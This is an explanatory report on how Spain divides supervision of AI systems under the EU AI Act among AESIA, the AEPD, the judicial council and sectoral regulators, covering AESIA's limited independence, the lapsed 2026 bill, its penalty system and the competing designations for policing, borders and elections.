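# Spain's AI supervision under the EU AI Act: AESIA, the AEPD and the sectoral authorities

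## What does the EU AI Act leave Spain to decide?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024 and applies directly in every member state, so Spain does not have to copy its rules into national law. Spain must still name the bodies that check AI systems on its territory and write the rules under which they impose penalties. It formally created a dedicated agency, AESIA (Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial), in 2023, before the Act was final. The government has twice proposed to divide the work among AESIA, the data protection agency (AEPD, Agencia Española de Protección de Datos), the council that governs Spain's judges (CGPJ, Consejo General del Poder Judicial), the financial supervisors and other sectoral bodies. Neither proposal has become law.

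Both proposals divide the work according to the Act's classification, and the later one cites specific provisions ("Article 5.1 d", "Annex III.6"), so the classification needs explaining first.

### Tiers, letters and numbers

The Act sorts uses of AI by the harm they could do, and the duties grow with the risk. *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), a dossier that the Spanish parliament's researchers compiled in August 2026, lists four categories: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and all other systems, which pose limited or minimal risk.

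Nobody may sell or use a prohibited practice in the EU. Article 5(1) originally contained eight:

- a) manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, to their significant harm
- b) exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or social and economic situation
- c) social scoring
- d) predicting that a person will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone
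- e) scraping facial images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- f) inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- g) sorting people by biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion, sexual orientation and the like
- h) identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement, with narrow exceptions

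Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025), the digital ministry's press note on the first Spanish draft, illustrates (a) with a chatbot that identifies users with a gambling addiction and subliminally steers them to a betting site. Its example for (b) is a toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

On 7 May 2026 the EU agreed to add two more systems to the prohibited list, on Spain's initiative and with French support, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). The ministry describes a ban on systems that generate sexual deepfakes, prompted by images of women and minors that Grok, the assistant on the social network X, had produced. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and applies from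 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

High-risk systems are legal but carry strict duties. A system can enter this tier because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device (Annex I of the Act lists the product laws), or because its use falls in one of the eight areas of Annex III:

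1. biometrics: remote identification (a), categorisation by sensitive traits (b), emotion recognition (c)
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment and the management of workers
5. essential private and public services, including credit scoring (b) and the pricing of life and health insurance (c)
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. the administration of justice (a) and democratic processes such as elections (b)

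The provider of a high-risk AI system, the company or public body that develops it and puts it on the market, needs a risk management process, technical documentation, control over the quality of its data, automatic records and human oversight. Some systems in the Act's eight listed areas are not high-risk, however. Under Article 6, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A supervisor who disagrees can reclassify the system under Article 80, so the choice of supervisor can affect whether these duties apply.

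Article 50 contains the transparency duties. A chatbot must be identified as a machine, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it.

### Four roles

The Act's terms for the authorities come from EU product-safety law. A *market surveillance authority* does most of the supervision. It inspects AI systems, receives complaints and reports of serious incidents, orders corrections and can take a system off the market. In the Spanish proposals, it also imposes the fines.

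A *notifying authority* approves and monitors the organisations that assess AI systems before sale. Once it has approved an organisation and notified the European Commission, that organisation is a *notified body*. For most Annex III systems, the provider checks its own system and signs a declaration, without a notified body. Outside assessment matters mainly for biometrics and for products whose own safety law already requires it.

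Providers can normally choose which notified body assesses their biometric systems. The exception is a system that police, immigration or asylum authorities will put into service. If the procedure calls for a notified body, Article 43(1) gives that job to the market surveillance authority for those areas, as the AEPD (2026) points out in its legal report on a revised Spanish draft. The same authority therefore certifies the system and later inspects it.

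The *single point of contact* is the national body that deals with the EU and the other member states. Spain's latest bill, Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), gives this role to AESIA. It would keep a public list of the authorities' contact details and coordinate their reports to the Commission on fines, prohibited practices and resources. The role would not put AESIA in charge of the other authorities, whose competences and independence the bill expressly preserves.

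### How free is the choice of supervisor?

The Act limits Spain's choice of supervisors by setting defaults. For high-risk AI in most regulated products, the default supervisor is the authority that already inspects the product. For AI that banks and insurers use in direct connection with their financial services, it is the existing financial supervisor. A member state can depart from these defaults in some circumstances, but the Spanish bill mostly keeps to them.

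Article 74(8) governs the areas where the Spanish proposals differ most. It covers the high-risk systems in points 6, 7 and 8 of Annex III, and the biometric systems in point 1 when they are used for law enforcement, border management, justice or democratic processes. For all of these, a member state can designate either a data protection authority or another body under the conditions of Articles 41 to 44 of Directive (EU) 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice.

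Those conditions are demanding. The people who run the body may not seek or take instructions from anyone. Parliament, the government, the head of state or an independent body must appoint them by a transparent procedure, for a term of at least four years, and can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the requirements of the post. The body must choose its own staff and have its own public annual budget. A department inside a ministry plainly does not qualify. The preamble that the Congreso de los Diputados published with the bill summarises these conditions as "un particular estatuto de independencia" (a particular status of independence), which is accurate but leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge whether a body meets them.

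Article 74(8) applies only to high-risk systems. Read literally, it therefore does not settle who must supervise prohibited practices (d) and (h), which are largely about policing. Its last sentence also bars market surveillance from affecting the independence of judicial authorities or interfering with them when they act in their judicial capacity. Presumably a supervisor may still examine software that a court has bought, so long as it does not review the ruling that a judge reached with the software's help.

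Outside these areas, the general standard of Article 70(1) applies. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, and can name several of each if that suits its administration. These authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". This standard is weaker than the one in Article 74(8) because it covers how an authority must behave, but not who appoints its head, for how long, or on what grounds the head can be dismissed.

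Article 70(3) requires member states to give their authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The AEPD quotes it at length because the government's impact assessment for the draft had put the cost of the new tasks at zero. The authorities must have enough permanently available staff who, between them, have a deep knowledge of AI technologies, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, and risks to fundamental rights, health and safety, and who know the relevant standards and legal requirements. Each state reviews these needs every year and reports to the Commission every two years on its authorities' funding and staff. The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, where the member states sit, for discussion and possible recommendations.

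### Other choices

Penalties are the largest remaining item. The Act sets maximum fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for prohibited practices, and leaves each state to design the procedure and the lesser measures. It also lets each state decide how far to fine its own public bodies. Spain's bill would give them reprimands and corrective measures instead of fines. This matters because the user of an AI system in policing, border control or the courts is nearly always a public body.

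Spain can also decide whether to let its police use real-time facial recognition in the exceptional cases the Act permits. These exceptions to prohibition (h), such as the search for victims of certain crimes, apply only if a member state writes them into its own law, with rules on who may request an authorisation and for which offences. The AEPD noted that the draft did none of this yet set penalties for using such systems outside the terms of an authorisation, which it called confusing. It asked the government either to add the missing rules or to adjust the text. The statement of purpose in the published bill still does not mention any such rules, and without them Spanish police cannot use the exceptions.

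### What stays in Brussels

The Act has never let Spain choose who supervises general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many different tasks and that products such as ChatGPT run on. The European Commission supervises them through its AI Office. A Spanish authority can investigate a recruitment tool that a Spanish firm has built on such a model, but the Commission is responsible for the model itself. Where one company makes both the model and the product, Article 75 of the original Act also gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the product.

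In November 2025 the Commission proposed to go further. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, would have made that last power exclusive and extended it to AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The legislature adopted the final text as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 8 July 2026. However much of the proposal survived there, the Spanish bill would not have needed rewriting on this point: its preamble excludes any infringement whose supervision EU law reserves to the Commission, and gives general-purpose models only as one example. (Article 3 of the same bill lists the providers of those models among the parties it applies to, which sits awkwardly with the exclusion.)

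### The timetable, and a bill that ran out of time

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's rules on national authorities and penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to have their supervisors in place. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported when the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

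On 11 March 2025, Spain's cabinet approved a draft law on the good use and governance of AI and announced that it would go through the urgent procedure. The public hearing was short, with comments due by 26 March (esmartcity.es, 2025), but the cabinet did not approve the bill until 26 May 2026, more than a year later. The version that the AEPD examined in its 2026 report was still an ordinary law of 37 articles. The approved bill had 41 and had become an organic law, the category that the Spanish Constitution requires for fundamental rights and the electoral system, among other matters. An organic law needs an absolute majority of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, in a final vote on the whole text.

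Congress published the bill on 12 June, sent it to its committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, and set 30 June as the deadline for amendments. That deadline was probably extended. El Derecho's *El CERMI reclama que la futura ley de IA garantice los derechos* (2026) reported on 28 July that CERMI, the main federation of disability organisations, had sent its proposed amendments to the parliamentary groups. One of them would give disability organisations a role in governing AESIA.

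On 5 October the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called a general election for 29 November and the cabinet approved the dissolution of parliament. Civio's *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026) counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals that lapsed as a result. Parliament will debate them again only if someone reintroduces them and the procedure starts over. González Senosiain's *La IA ya no está en el horizonte* (2026) names the AI bill as one of those that lapsed.

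In early December 2026, Spain has no AI bill before parliament. The Constitution allows the new Congress up to 25 days after an election to convene, and a government would then have to be willing to present a replacement bill. A reintroduced bill may also fail. elDiario.es' *Decenas de leyes en el aire por el adelanto electoral* (2026) notes that the cinema bill, which lapsed because of an election in 2023, has now lapsed again.

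This already affects the prohibited practices. In March 2025 the digital ministry said that fines for them would be possible from 2 August 2025 under the penalty rules in its draft. Those rules never took effect. This matters because, according to the preamble of the 2026 bill, only a rule with the rank of a statute can define infringements, grade the penalties and confer the power to impose them in Spain. Acts of parliament have that rank, as do the decree-laws that a government may issue in urgent cases, but ordinary regulations do not. For high-risk systems in the Annex III areas, the Omnibus has given the next government just under a year to adopt such a rule.

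## What is AESIA, who runs it and what can it do?

AESIA is a state agency under Spain's digital ministry, based in A Coruña, Galicia. The cabinet approved its founding decree in August 2023, and it has had a director since June 2024. It supervises AI systems, advises and trains the companies and public bodies that use them, promotes the Spanish AI sector, and inspects and penalises where EU rules give it that power. It is doubtful whether it can penalise anyone yet, because Spain has not passed the law that would define the infringements.

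### An agency older than the AI Act

Spain began setting up AESIA more than two years before the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024. The budget law for 2022, dated 28 December 2021, authorised the government to promote a law creating the agency. Spanish law requires an act of parliament to create a body of this kind, and the start-ups law of 21 December 2022 met that requirement. BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), the founding decree published in the official gazette, explains that the government started early because the Commission's proposal for the Act would have required each member state to select one "national supervisory authority", and it wanted a body ready for that role. The final Act requires notifying and market surveillance authorities instead, so the single role Spain had in mind no longer exists in that form.

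The cabinet chose A Coruña as AESIA's seat on 5 December 2022, under a procedure for spreading state bodies around the country. The city offered a building called La Terraza, and having suitable, equipped premises counted in a candidate's favour.

The decree entered into force on 3 September 2023 and gave the governing council three months to hold its first session, where it also had to appoint a director. The appointment came about six months late. According to *The Governing Council of AESIA appoints Ignasi Belda as Director-General* (2024), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, the selection process started only on 8 April 2024 and ended on 12 June. It drew 106 candidates, and a committee of experts advised the agency's president on the choice.

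### How close AESIA is to the ministry

AESIA is an *agencia estatal* (state agency), a type of public body with its own legal personality, assets and management autonomy. The decree defines this autonomy narrowly, as the capacity to manage the means AESIA receives to reach agreed objectives. Those objectives come from a multi-year management contract, which the digital and finance ministries approve. AESIA's initial action plan, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024), similarly defends this legal form as offering more flexible management in return for accountability for results. This arrangement may suit a public service, but it does not protect a supervisor from a minister who disagrees with it.

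The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, a senior post in the digital ministry, is automatically AESIA's president and chairs its governing council (Consejo Rector). The council has eight other members:

- AESIA's director
- four officials from the ministry responsible for digital affairs
- one official each from the finance and industry ministries
- one AI expert, whom two advisory bodies propose jointly

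The minister formally appoints these members. The council decides by majority, and the president breaks ties. The decree still uses the 2023 ministry names, from when economic and digital affairs were one department. If the four seats have followed the digital portfolio, the ministry that now holds it has five of the nine votes.

The director answers to the president and must follow the ministry's guidelines in running the agency. The council appoints and dismisses the director on the president's proposal. The article on the post requires the director to have qualifications and experience, particularly in AI, and to hold no other job, but it sets no term of office or grounds for dismissal. AESIA therefore fails at least three of the conditions that apply to supervisors in the Article 74(8) areas: freedom from instructions, a minimum term and protection against dismissal.

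Other features support AESIA's independence. Its decisions end the administrative route, so a company that disagrees goes to court, and the minister cannot overturn the decision on appeal. The decree published in the BOE also lists "technical independence", based on the professionalism of the staff, among the agency's principles. The 2024 action plan shortens this to "independence", although the rules on who appoints and instructs the director had not changed.

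AESIA both promotes AI and supervises it. The decree lists twelve competences, and supervision is the eleventh, after voluntary certification for private firms, stimulating the AI market and helping to carry out public programmes. A single department handles certification, investigations and supervision, so it could in principle certify a system and later investigate it. The director also approves annual prizes for organisations that earn AESIA's quality seal. By August 2024, with the Act adopted, AESIA had moved supervision to the top of its list of functions. It had also added a plan for an AI safety institute, which would study the risks of AI and coordinate with similar institutes abroad.

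### The two directors

Ignasi Belda, the first director, had a professional and academic background in AI. He set up the A Coruña office and left after less than nineteen months. The council approved his departure on 18 December 2025, effective 6 January 2026. BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026) records that he left "a petición propia" (at his own request) and gives no further reason.

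Alberto Gago took over the next day, under a second notice with the same title, BOE's *Resolución de 24 de diciembre de 2025* (2026). His background is in public policy, and he studied translation, European law, data protection and international relations, according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Alberto Gago, new director of the Spanish Agency for Artificial Intelligence Supervision* (2025). He spent eight years at the European Commission, first on health policy and then on the EU's data laws, and four as an adviser to Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. As an adviser, he helped to set up AESIA and took part in the negotiations on the AI Act during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU. Just before his appointment, he ran the secretariat's office for the Spain Digital 2030 strategy and international affairs.

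The ministry says the change is meant to begin a new stage in which AESIA gives citizens security and confidence in the use of AI. It also says it chose Gago partly for his deep knowledge of the secretariat. That knowledge should help AESIA, which depends heavily on the secretariat. But his closeness to the secretariat is less reassuring in a supervisor, because the secretary of state he worked under proposed him, chairs the council that appointed him, and could propose his dismissal.

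### What it has done so far

In the same announcement, which has the most recent official figures on AESIA's size, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation said it expected the agency to reach 55 employees in the first quarter of 2026. Under the founding decree, the ministry pays for AESIA's spending until a budget law gives the agency its own budget.

Under Belda, AESIA took part in about 20 EU working groups and opened a channel for citizens, which received more than 500 queries about the proper use of AI. The ministry's list of achievements for the period includes no inspections or penalties. That fits the decree's original plan for voluntary supervision through quality seals until the EU rules applied. The decree also planned operational guides to help companies meet the EU requirements.

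The secretariat led Spain's regulatory sandbox, and AESIA had a supporting role. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which companies test whether their AI systems comply with the rules, with guidance from an authority. Royal Decree 817/2023, of 8 November 2023, created the Spanish sandbox so that companies could try out the AI Act's requirements while the Act was still a proposal. The 2026 bill would have repealed that decree and made AESIA responsible for the new sandbox that the final Act requires.

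### Can AESIA fine anyone today?

*Información Institucional*, a short official description of AESIA, states that the agency is responsible for inspection, verification and sanctions under the AI Act. The Act's rules on penalties have applied since 2 August 2025, but that alone does not show that AESIA has had full power to fine since then.

The government's own bill contradicts this, because under its preamble only a statute can establish infringements and penalty powers. AESIA's founding decree is only a regulation that the cabinet approved, and it gives AESIA only the sanctioning functions that EU rules assign to it. The EU rules leave the choice of authority and the penalty procedure to Spain, which put both in the bill that has now lapsed. Therefore, no text in force gives AESIA the power to impose penalties.

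The AI Act applies directly, defines the prohibited practices and sets the maximum fine for them, but it does not settle which Spanish body imposes the fine, how the procedure runs or how to grade lesser breaches. The start-ups law is an act of parliament, but it provided only for the agency's creation. The preamble's reading looks like the better one, and a company that AESIA fined today would have a strong case in court.

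The same gap affects the other authorities in the bill, but they can still use their powers under other laws. If an AI system also breaches data protection, consumer or employment law, the authority responsible for that law can act. The bill would have left those laws intact.

AESIA has a stronger legal basis for inspections, since its founding decree gives it an inspection function and it does not need a list of infringements to request documents. But the bill would also have made obstructing an inspection an infringement. Without the bill, AESIA cannot impose an AI-specific fine on a company that refuses to cooperate.

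A later law will probably not allow penalties for earlier conduct, because the Spanish Constitution forbids punishing acts that were not infringements when they took place. A company that stops using a prohibited system before the new law enters into force may therefore escape a fine under it, while one that continues would not.

### Fines in the 2026 bill

The text the Congreso de los Diputados published has no legal force, but it is the most developed version of the penalty system and the obvious starting point for a new government. It sorts infringements into three grades, with two ceilings for the most serious grade. For companies, the ceiling is a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

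| Grade | Examples | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Very serious | Selling or using a prohibited system | €35 million or 7% |
| Very serious | Failing to report a serious incident with a high-risk system | €15 million or 3% |
| Serious | Selling a high-risk system without the required assessment; publishing an unlabelled deepfake; obstructing an inspection | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Minor | Giving an authority incomplete information; failing to draw up the EU declaration of conformity | €500,000 or 0.5% |

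For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the authority may apply the lower of the two figures. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million that used a prohibited system would then face a fine of at most €700,000, instead of the €35 million possible under the general rule.

The preamble describes these ceilings as in line with Article 99 of the AI Act. None exceeds the Act's limits, but the ceiling in the third row is well below them. For most breaches of the duties on high-risk systems and transparency, the Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A company with a turnover of €1 billion that sold a high-risk system without the required assessment could be fined up to €30 million under the Act's limits and up to €10 million under the Spanish ones.

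Companies could reduce the fine further. An offender who admits responsibility once the procedure has started gets 25% off the proposed fine, and voluntary payment before the decision takes off another 25%. With both discounts, a proposed fine of €10 million becomes €5 million. In exchange, the company gives up any administrative appeal. If it later challenges the fine, it has to pay back the discount.

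For minor infringements, the authority can issue a formal warning instead of a fine if the company admits the breach and corrects it in time. The authority does not publish these warnings.

Authorities would have 18 months to decide a serious or very serious case and nine months for a minor one. A case that misses its deadline lapses, but the authority can open a new one within the limitation period of one, three or five years, depending on how serious the infringement is. AESIA would publish every authority's penalties within 15 working days of learning of them.

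### Stopping a system

The bill would let the authority order an AI system's withdrawal, disconnection or prohibition, which may matter more than the fine if the system is dangerous. The authority could do this in cases of prohibited practices or where the system has caused a serious incident, provided it gives reasons for finding an unacceptable or serious risk.

Before it reaches a decision, the authority could also block sales, have the system disabled at once or warn the public. In urgent cases it could do so even before it opens a penalty procedure, for up to three months. For AI in critical infrastructure, it would first need a report from the national centre that protects such infrastructure.

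An offender who ignored the final decision would face further fines to force compliance, each up to 10% of the original fine. The authority could repeat them for as long as the breach continued.

### Complaints

Any person or company with reason to suspect a breach of the Act could complain. AESIA would run a single window for complaints and have ten working days to forward each one to the competent authority. That authority could inspect, order corrections, open a penalty procedure, or close the case and explain why.

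Filing a complaint would not make someone a party to the penalty procedure. A job applicant who reports a discriminatory recruitment tool could trigger an investigation without gaining a party's rights in that procedure. The preamble describes complaints as a way to detect problems, and the design is adequate for that purpose. It offers little to complainants who want a remedy, because they would have to seek one under other laws.

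Employees who report a breach that they discovered at work would have the protection of Spain's 2023 whistleblower law, including against retaliation.

### Public bodies: a warning and an order

Article 39 of the bill exempts public bodies from fines. Instead, the authority declares the infringement, issues a warning and orders whatever is necessary to end the conduct or correct its effects. The exemption covers national and regional administrations and constitutional bodies.

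The authority can notify the department responsible for personnel, which considers whether to discipline anyone. If the body had ignored earlier reports or orders, the authority records this in its decision and can impose stronger corrective measures, but the decision may not single out individuals.

Enforcement against public bodies is the weak point, because periodic fines are a percentage of the original fine and public bodies are exempt from that fine. A ministry that ignored an order to stop using an AI system would apparently face another order, possible disciplinary proceedings and bad publicity. A private company that supplied the system could still be fined for its own breaches, so the exemption does not remove all financial pressure from the public sector's use of AI.

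Under the bill, a police force that breaks the rules on facial recognition faces a warning and a corrective order, whatever the grade of the infringement. Article 21 lists six serious infringements in the use of real-time identification, such as operating without authorisation or outside its limits. Article 14 treats the use of the same technology outside the Act's exceptions as very serious, and where one act fits both descriptions, the heavier penalty applies. Failing to request authorisation for a later search of recorded images, for example to find a particular suspect, is a minor infringement.

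### The planned reform of AESIA

The bill's second additional provision deals with AESIA's dependence on the ministry. It calls for "full organic and functional independence" and lists the guarantees a later reform would have to contain.

| | Founding decree (in force) | Reform under the 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Director follows ministry guidelines | None from any public or private body in supervision, inspection and penalties |
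| Appointment | Council, on the secretary of state's proposal | Transparent procedure, without further detail |
| Term | None in the article on the director | Fixed, length left open |
| Dismissal | Council, on the secretary of state's proposal | Only on listed grounds, list left open |
| Resources | Ministry's budget until AESIA has its own | Sufficient staff, money and technical means |

The provision requires the government only to launch AESIA's reform within six months of the law's entry into force. It sets no date for finishing it, although the preamble gives a maximum of six months for the conversion. The provision also does not specify what type of body AESIA would become. It refers to the article of Spain's public-sector law that lists the types of state body, which include both state agencies, which AESIA already is, and independent administrative authorities.

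Under the bill, the one consequence of delay would be that AESIA could not use its powers over AI in elections until the reform entered into force.

A new government could start reforming AESIA without waiting for another AI law. The cabinet can amend the royal decree that sets AESIA's current rules, and could probably use an amendment to add a fixed term and grounds for dismissal. Turning AESIA into an independent administrative authority would require an act of parliament.

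## Which authority supervises which AI system?

AESIA would supervise most AI systems under both the 2025 draft law and the 2026 bill, including those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. The two texts differ mainly on policing, elections and biometrics. Article 6 of the 2025 draft (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*) assigned AI systems used in policing and border control to the data protection authorities, those used in courts to the judicial council's data protection directorate, and those used in elections to the electoral board (Junta Electoral Central, JEC). The 2026 bill would move policing systems to the judicial council and election systems to AESIA. The AEPD would keep border control systems and gain most other systems for biometric identification and categorisation.

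The letters and numbers in the table refer to Article 5(1) and Annex III of the AI Act. "AEPD" includes the regional data protection authorities, which both texts designate for their own areas of competence.

| AI system | 2025 draft | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited practices** | | |
| (a) manipulation, (b) exploiting vulnerabilities, (c) social scoring, (f) emotions at work or school | AESIA, except in policing and borders (AEPD), courts (CGPJ) and elections (JEC) | AESIA |
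| (d) predicting crime from profiling alone | AEPD | CGPJ |
| (e) scraping facial images | As for (a) | AEPD |
| (g) sorting people by sensitive traits | AEPD | AEPD |
| (h) live identification by police | AEPD | CGPJ |
| **High-risk systems** | | |
| 1 biometrics, general use | AESIA | AEPD; AESIA for emotion recognition |
| 1 biometrics in policing | AEPD | CGPJ |
| 1 biometrics at borders | AEPD | AEPD |
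| 1 biometrics in courts | Nobody named | CGPJ |
| 1 biometrics in elections | Nobody named | AESIA, mostly after its reform |
| 2 infrastructure, 3 education, 4 employment | AESIA | AESIA |
| 5 essential services, except (b) and (c) | AESIA | AESIA |
| 5(b) credit scoring | Bank of Spain, CNMV | Bank of Spain, CNMV |
| 5(c) life and health insurance | Insurance directorate | Insurance directorate |
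| 6 law enforcement | AEPD | CGPJ |
| 7 migration, asylum and borders | AEPD | AEPD |
| 8(a) courts | CGPJ | CGPJ |
| 8(b) elections | JEC | AESIA, after its reform |
| Regulated products | Existing regulators | Existing regulators; AESIA for radio equipment |
| **Transparency duties** | AESIA | AESIA |

Under the draft, which authority supervised a prohibited practice often depended on where the system was used. AESIA generally supervised social scoring, but the AEPD supervised social scoring by the police. Under the bill, the supervisor depends only on the type of practice, so AESIA would also supervise social scoring by the police, even though AESIA's director follows ministry guidelines. Article 74(8) of the AI Act does not prevent this, because it covers only high-risk systems.

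The bill also divides police biometrics between two authorities. A police tool that sorts people by ethnicity goes to the AEPD if it counts as practice (g), and to the judicial council if it is only high-risk. The Act exempts some police work from (g), so the two authorities could disagree about which of them is competent. The government's slides on the bill, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), present AESIA as the "árbitro" (referee) of the system, but no clause in the bill lets AESIA settle such a dispute. An authority whose decision could affect another's competences only has to request a report from that authority first, which is due within ten working days.

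### One face identification system, four users

Suppose a company sells software that compares faces on camera with a list of people.

A remote biometric identification system that a shop uses to spot known shoplifters is high-risk under point 1(a) of Annex III. AESIA would have supervised it under the earlier draft, but the bill would give that role to the AEPD. The bill's preamble justifies the change by citing the AEPD's specialisation.

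If the police run the software on recorded footage to find a suspect, it is still a high-risk system. The AEPD would supervise it under the draft, and the judicial council would do so under the bill. The same authorities would supervise live use in the street, but that use falls under prohibition (h). Under the bill, the judicial council would also be the notified body for police systems, so it would carry out any outside assessment the software needs.

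When officers at a border post use the software for border control, the AEPD supervises it under both the draft and the bill. If they use it to look for a robbery suspect, that is law enforcement, which the bill assigns to the judicial council. The draft avoided this split by giving the AEPD both areas. A passport gate that only checks whether travellers are who they claim to be falls outside this category in both texts.

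The draft named no authority to supervise biometric systems used by courts. It excluded biometrics in the justice system from AESIA's share, gave the AEPD only biometrics for policing and borders, and gave the judicial council's directorate only point 8(a), which does not include biometrics. The secretary of state for digitalisation and AI would therefore have chosen the authority under a residual clause. The bill instead assigns biometrics in court to the judicial council.

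### Why policing moved to the judicial council

The bill's preamble does not explain the move. It mentions the judicial council only for "AI systems for justice" and assigns "the rest" to AESIA, so someone who read only the preamble would conclude that AESIA supervises police AI. The most likely explanation is the AEPD's report 0005/2026 on an intermediate draft. In that report, the AEPD asked the government to reconsider making it responsible for practices (d) and (h) and the law enforcement systems in point 6 of Annex III. The bill moved all three, along with police biometrics under point 1, which the AEPD had not mentioned in its request.

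The AEPD argued that it is not the only authority that supervises data in criminal matters. Under Spanish law, the judicial council's directorate and a unit of the public prosecutor's office supervise data that courts and prosecutors process for judicial purposes. Practices (d) and (h) and point 6 all concern preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, so the AEPD argued that these bodies should supervise the AI systems involved too, and that Article 74(8) allows this.

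The AEPD's argument holds for systems that assess the reliability of evidence in a criminal case, or that investigators use under a judge's direction. It is much weaker for police work before a case reaches a court. For example, point 6 includes software that estimates who is likely to become a victim of crime, which the police may use before there is a suspect or a case, and without a judge's involvement. Under data protection law, the AEPD and its regional counterparts supervise the processing of ordinary police data. The argument therefore supports dividing supervision of point 6 systems by the stage of the case, rather than giving all of it to the judicial council.

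Having a single AI supervisor oversee a police tool from the first patrol to the trial has some merit, and the Act does not require that supervisor to be the data protection authority. But the AEPD would still supervise the personal data in the tool, so police forces would have to deal with two authorities. The AEPD also had a practical reason to want less work, because the government had budgeted nothing for its new tasks.

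The judicial council had asked for a narrower role. According to a notice in the official gazette (BOE, 2026), it asked on 31 October 2024 to be the market surveillance authority for AI systems that may affect the administration of justice, in order to protect judicial independence. The 2025 draft granted that request. Judicial independence is a good reason to keep a ministry's agency out of the courts, but it has little to do with police software. It is unclear whether the council also wanted to supervise AI used in policing. The parliamentary dossier on the bill, compiled by the Congreso de los Diputados, does not reproduce the judicial council's opinion or that of the Council of State, the government's senior advisory body.

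The bill follows the AEPD's reasoning only in part, because it does not designate the prosecutors' unit. The judges' governing body would supervise prosecutors' AI systems, although prosecutors would keep their own data supervisor.

Under the bill, regional authorities would also lose a role in supervising police AI. The draft would presumably have let the Catalan data protection authority supervise AI in the Catalan police, whereas the judicial council is a national body. Jove Villares (2025) examined how the regions could take part in supervision under the draft and where the authorities' work was most likely to overlap.

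Someone could also challenge the judicial council's designation on formal grounds, because the Spanish Constitution requires an organic law to set the council's functions. The bill as a whole is an organic law, but its fifth final provision gives that rank to only three provisions, and the one that assigns policing to the council is not among them.

### Elections: a designation that has to wait

The bill would add AESIA's role in elections to the electoral law. AESIA would supervise high-risk systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote, such as a chatbot built to persuade undecided voters. This category excludes tools whose output voters never see, such as software that plans a campaign's logistics. AESIA would also supervise biometric identification and categorisation in democratic processes.

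Most of the bill would enter into force the day after its publication, but this designation would wait for AESIA's independence reform.

Neither the preamble nor the parliamentary dossier explains why the government dropped the electoral board or gives the board's position. One possible reason is that its members' terms may be too short. The conditions behind Article 74(8) require a term of at least four years, but board members serve until a new board takes over at the start of the next parliament, which can be sooner if there is an early election. This does not explain the choice of AESIA, however, which currently guarantees no minimum term.

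The text of the bill, published by the Congreso de los Diputados, does not clearly settle who would supervise electoral AI in the meantime. Two clauses point to AESIA:

- Article 5(2)(h) gives it systems subject to the Act's transparency duties "or another obligation" that Article 5 does not cover. High-risk electoral systems fit that description.
- Article 5(9) lets the cabinet choose an authority for cases that the law does not expressly cover, on a proposal from the secretary of state. AESIA is competent by default until the cabinet does so.

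The better reading is that the specific rule on elections, with its delay, overrides the general first clause. Read literally, the first clause would make AESIA the supervisor of electoral AI on the day the law entered into force, which would make the delay pointless. It would also conflict with Article 74(8), because AESIA does not yet meet the conditions for supervising these systems, and EU law takes precedence over Spanish law.

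The cabinet might resolve the conflict with Article 74(8) by using Article 5(9) to designate the AEPD, which is independent. But it is debatable whether Article 5(9) applies, because the bill expressly covers elections, though in a provision that has not yet taken effect. If it applies and the cabinet makes no choice, AESIA becomes the default authority, which again conflicts with Article 74(8). Until the reform or a valid cabinet decision, no authority could lawfully supervise high-risk electoral AI. This gap would matter little before 2 December 2027, when the duties for these systems start to apply.

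AESIA could act earlier in two cases. It would have immediate power over prohibited manipulation of voters, because its share includes practice (a) with no exception for elections. It would also supervise, from the start, emotion recognition in elections, such as a system that reads voters' reactions to a speech. The second case looks like a drafting mistake, because Article 74(8) also covers biometrics in democratic processes.

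### Live face identification by the police

The 2025 draft set out a procedure for the exceptions to prohibition (h). A police force would apply to an administrative court for each use, naming the people it was looking for, the area, the reasons and the period, which could be up to a month and renewable. The court would have 48 hours to decide, and if it did not respond in that time, the application would be treated as refused.

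In an urgent case, the police could start using the system first and apply for court approval within 24 hours. If the court refused or did not answer, they had to stop at once and delete the results. They could run the system for up to 72 hours without a court's approval. They also had to report each decision to the AEPD, including the number of people affected.

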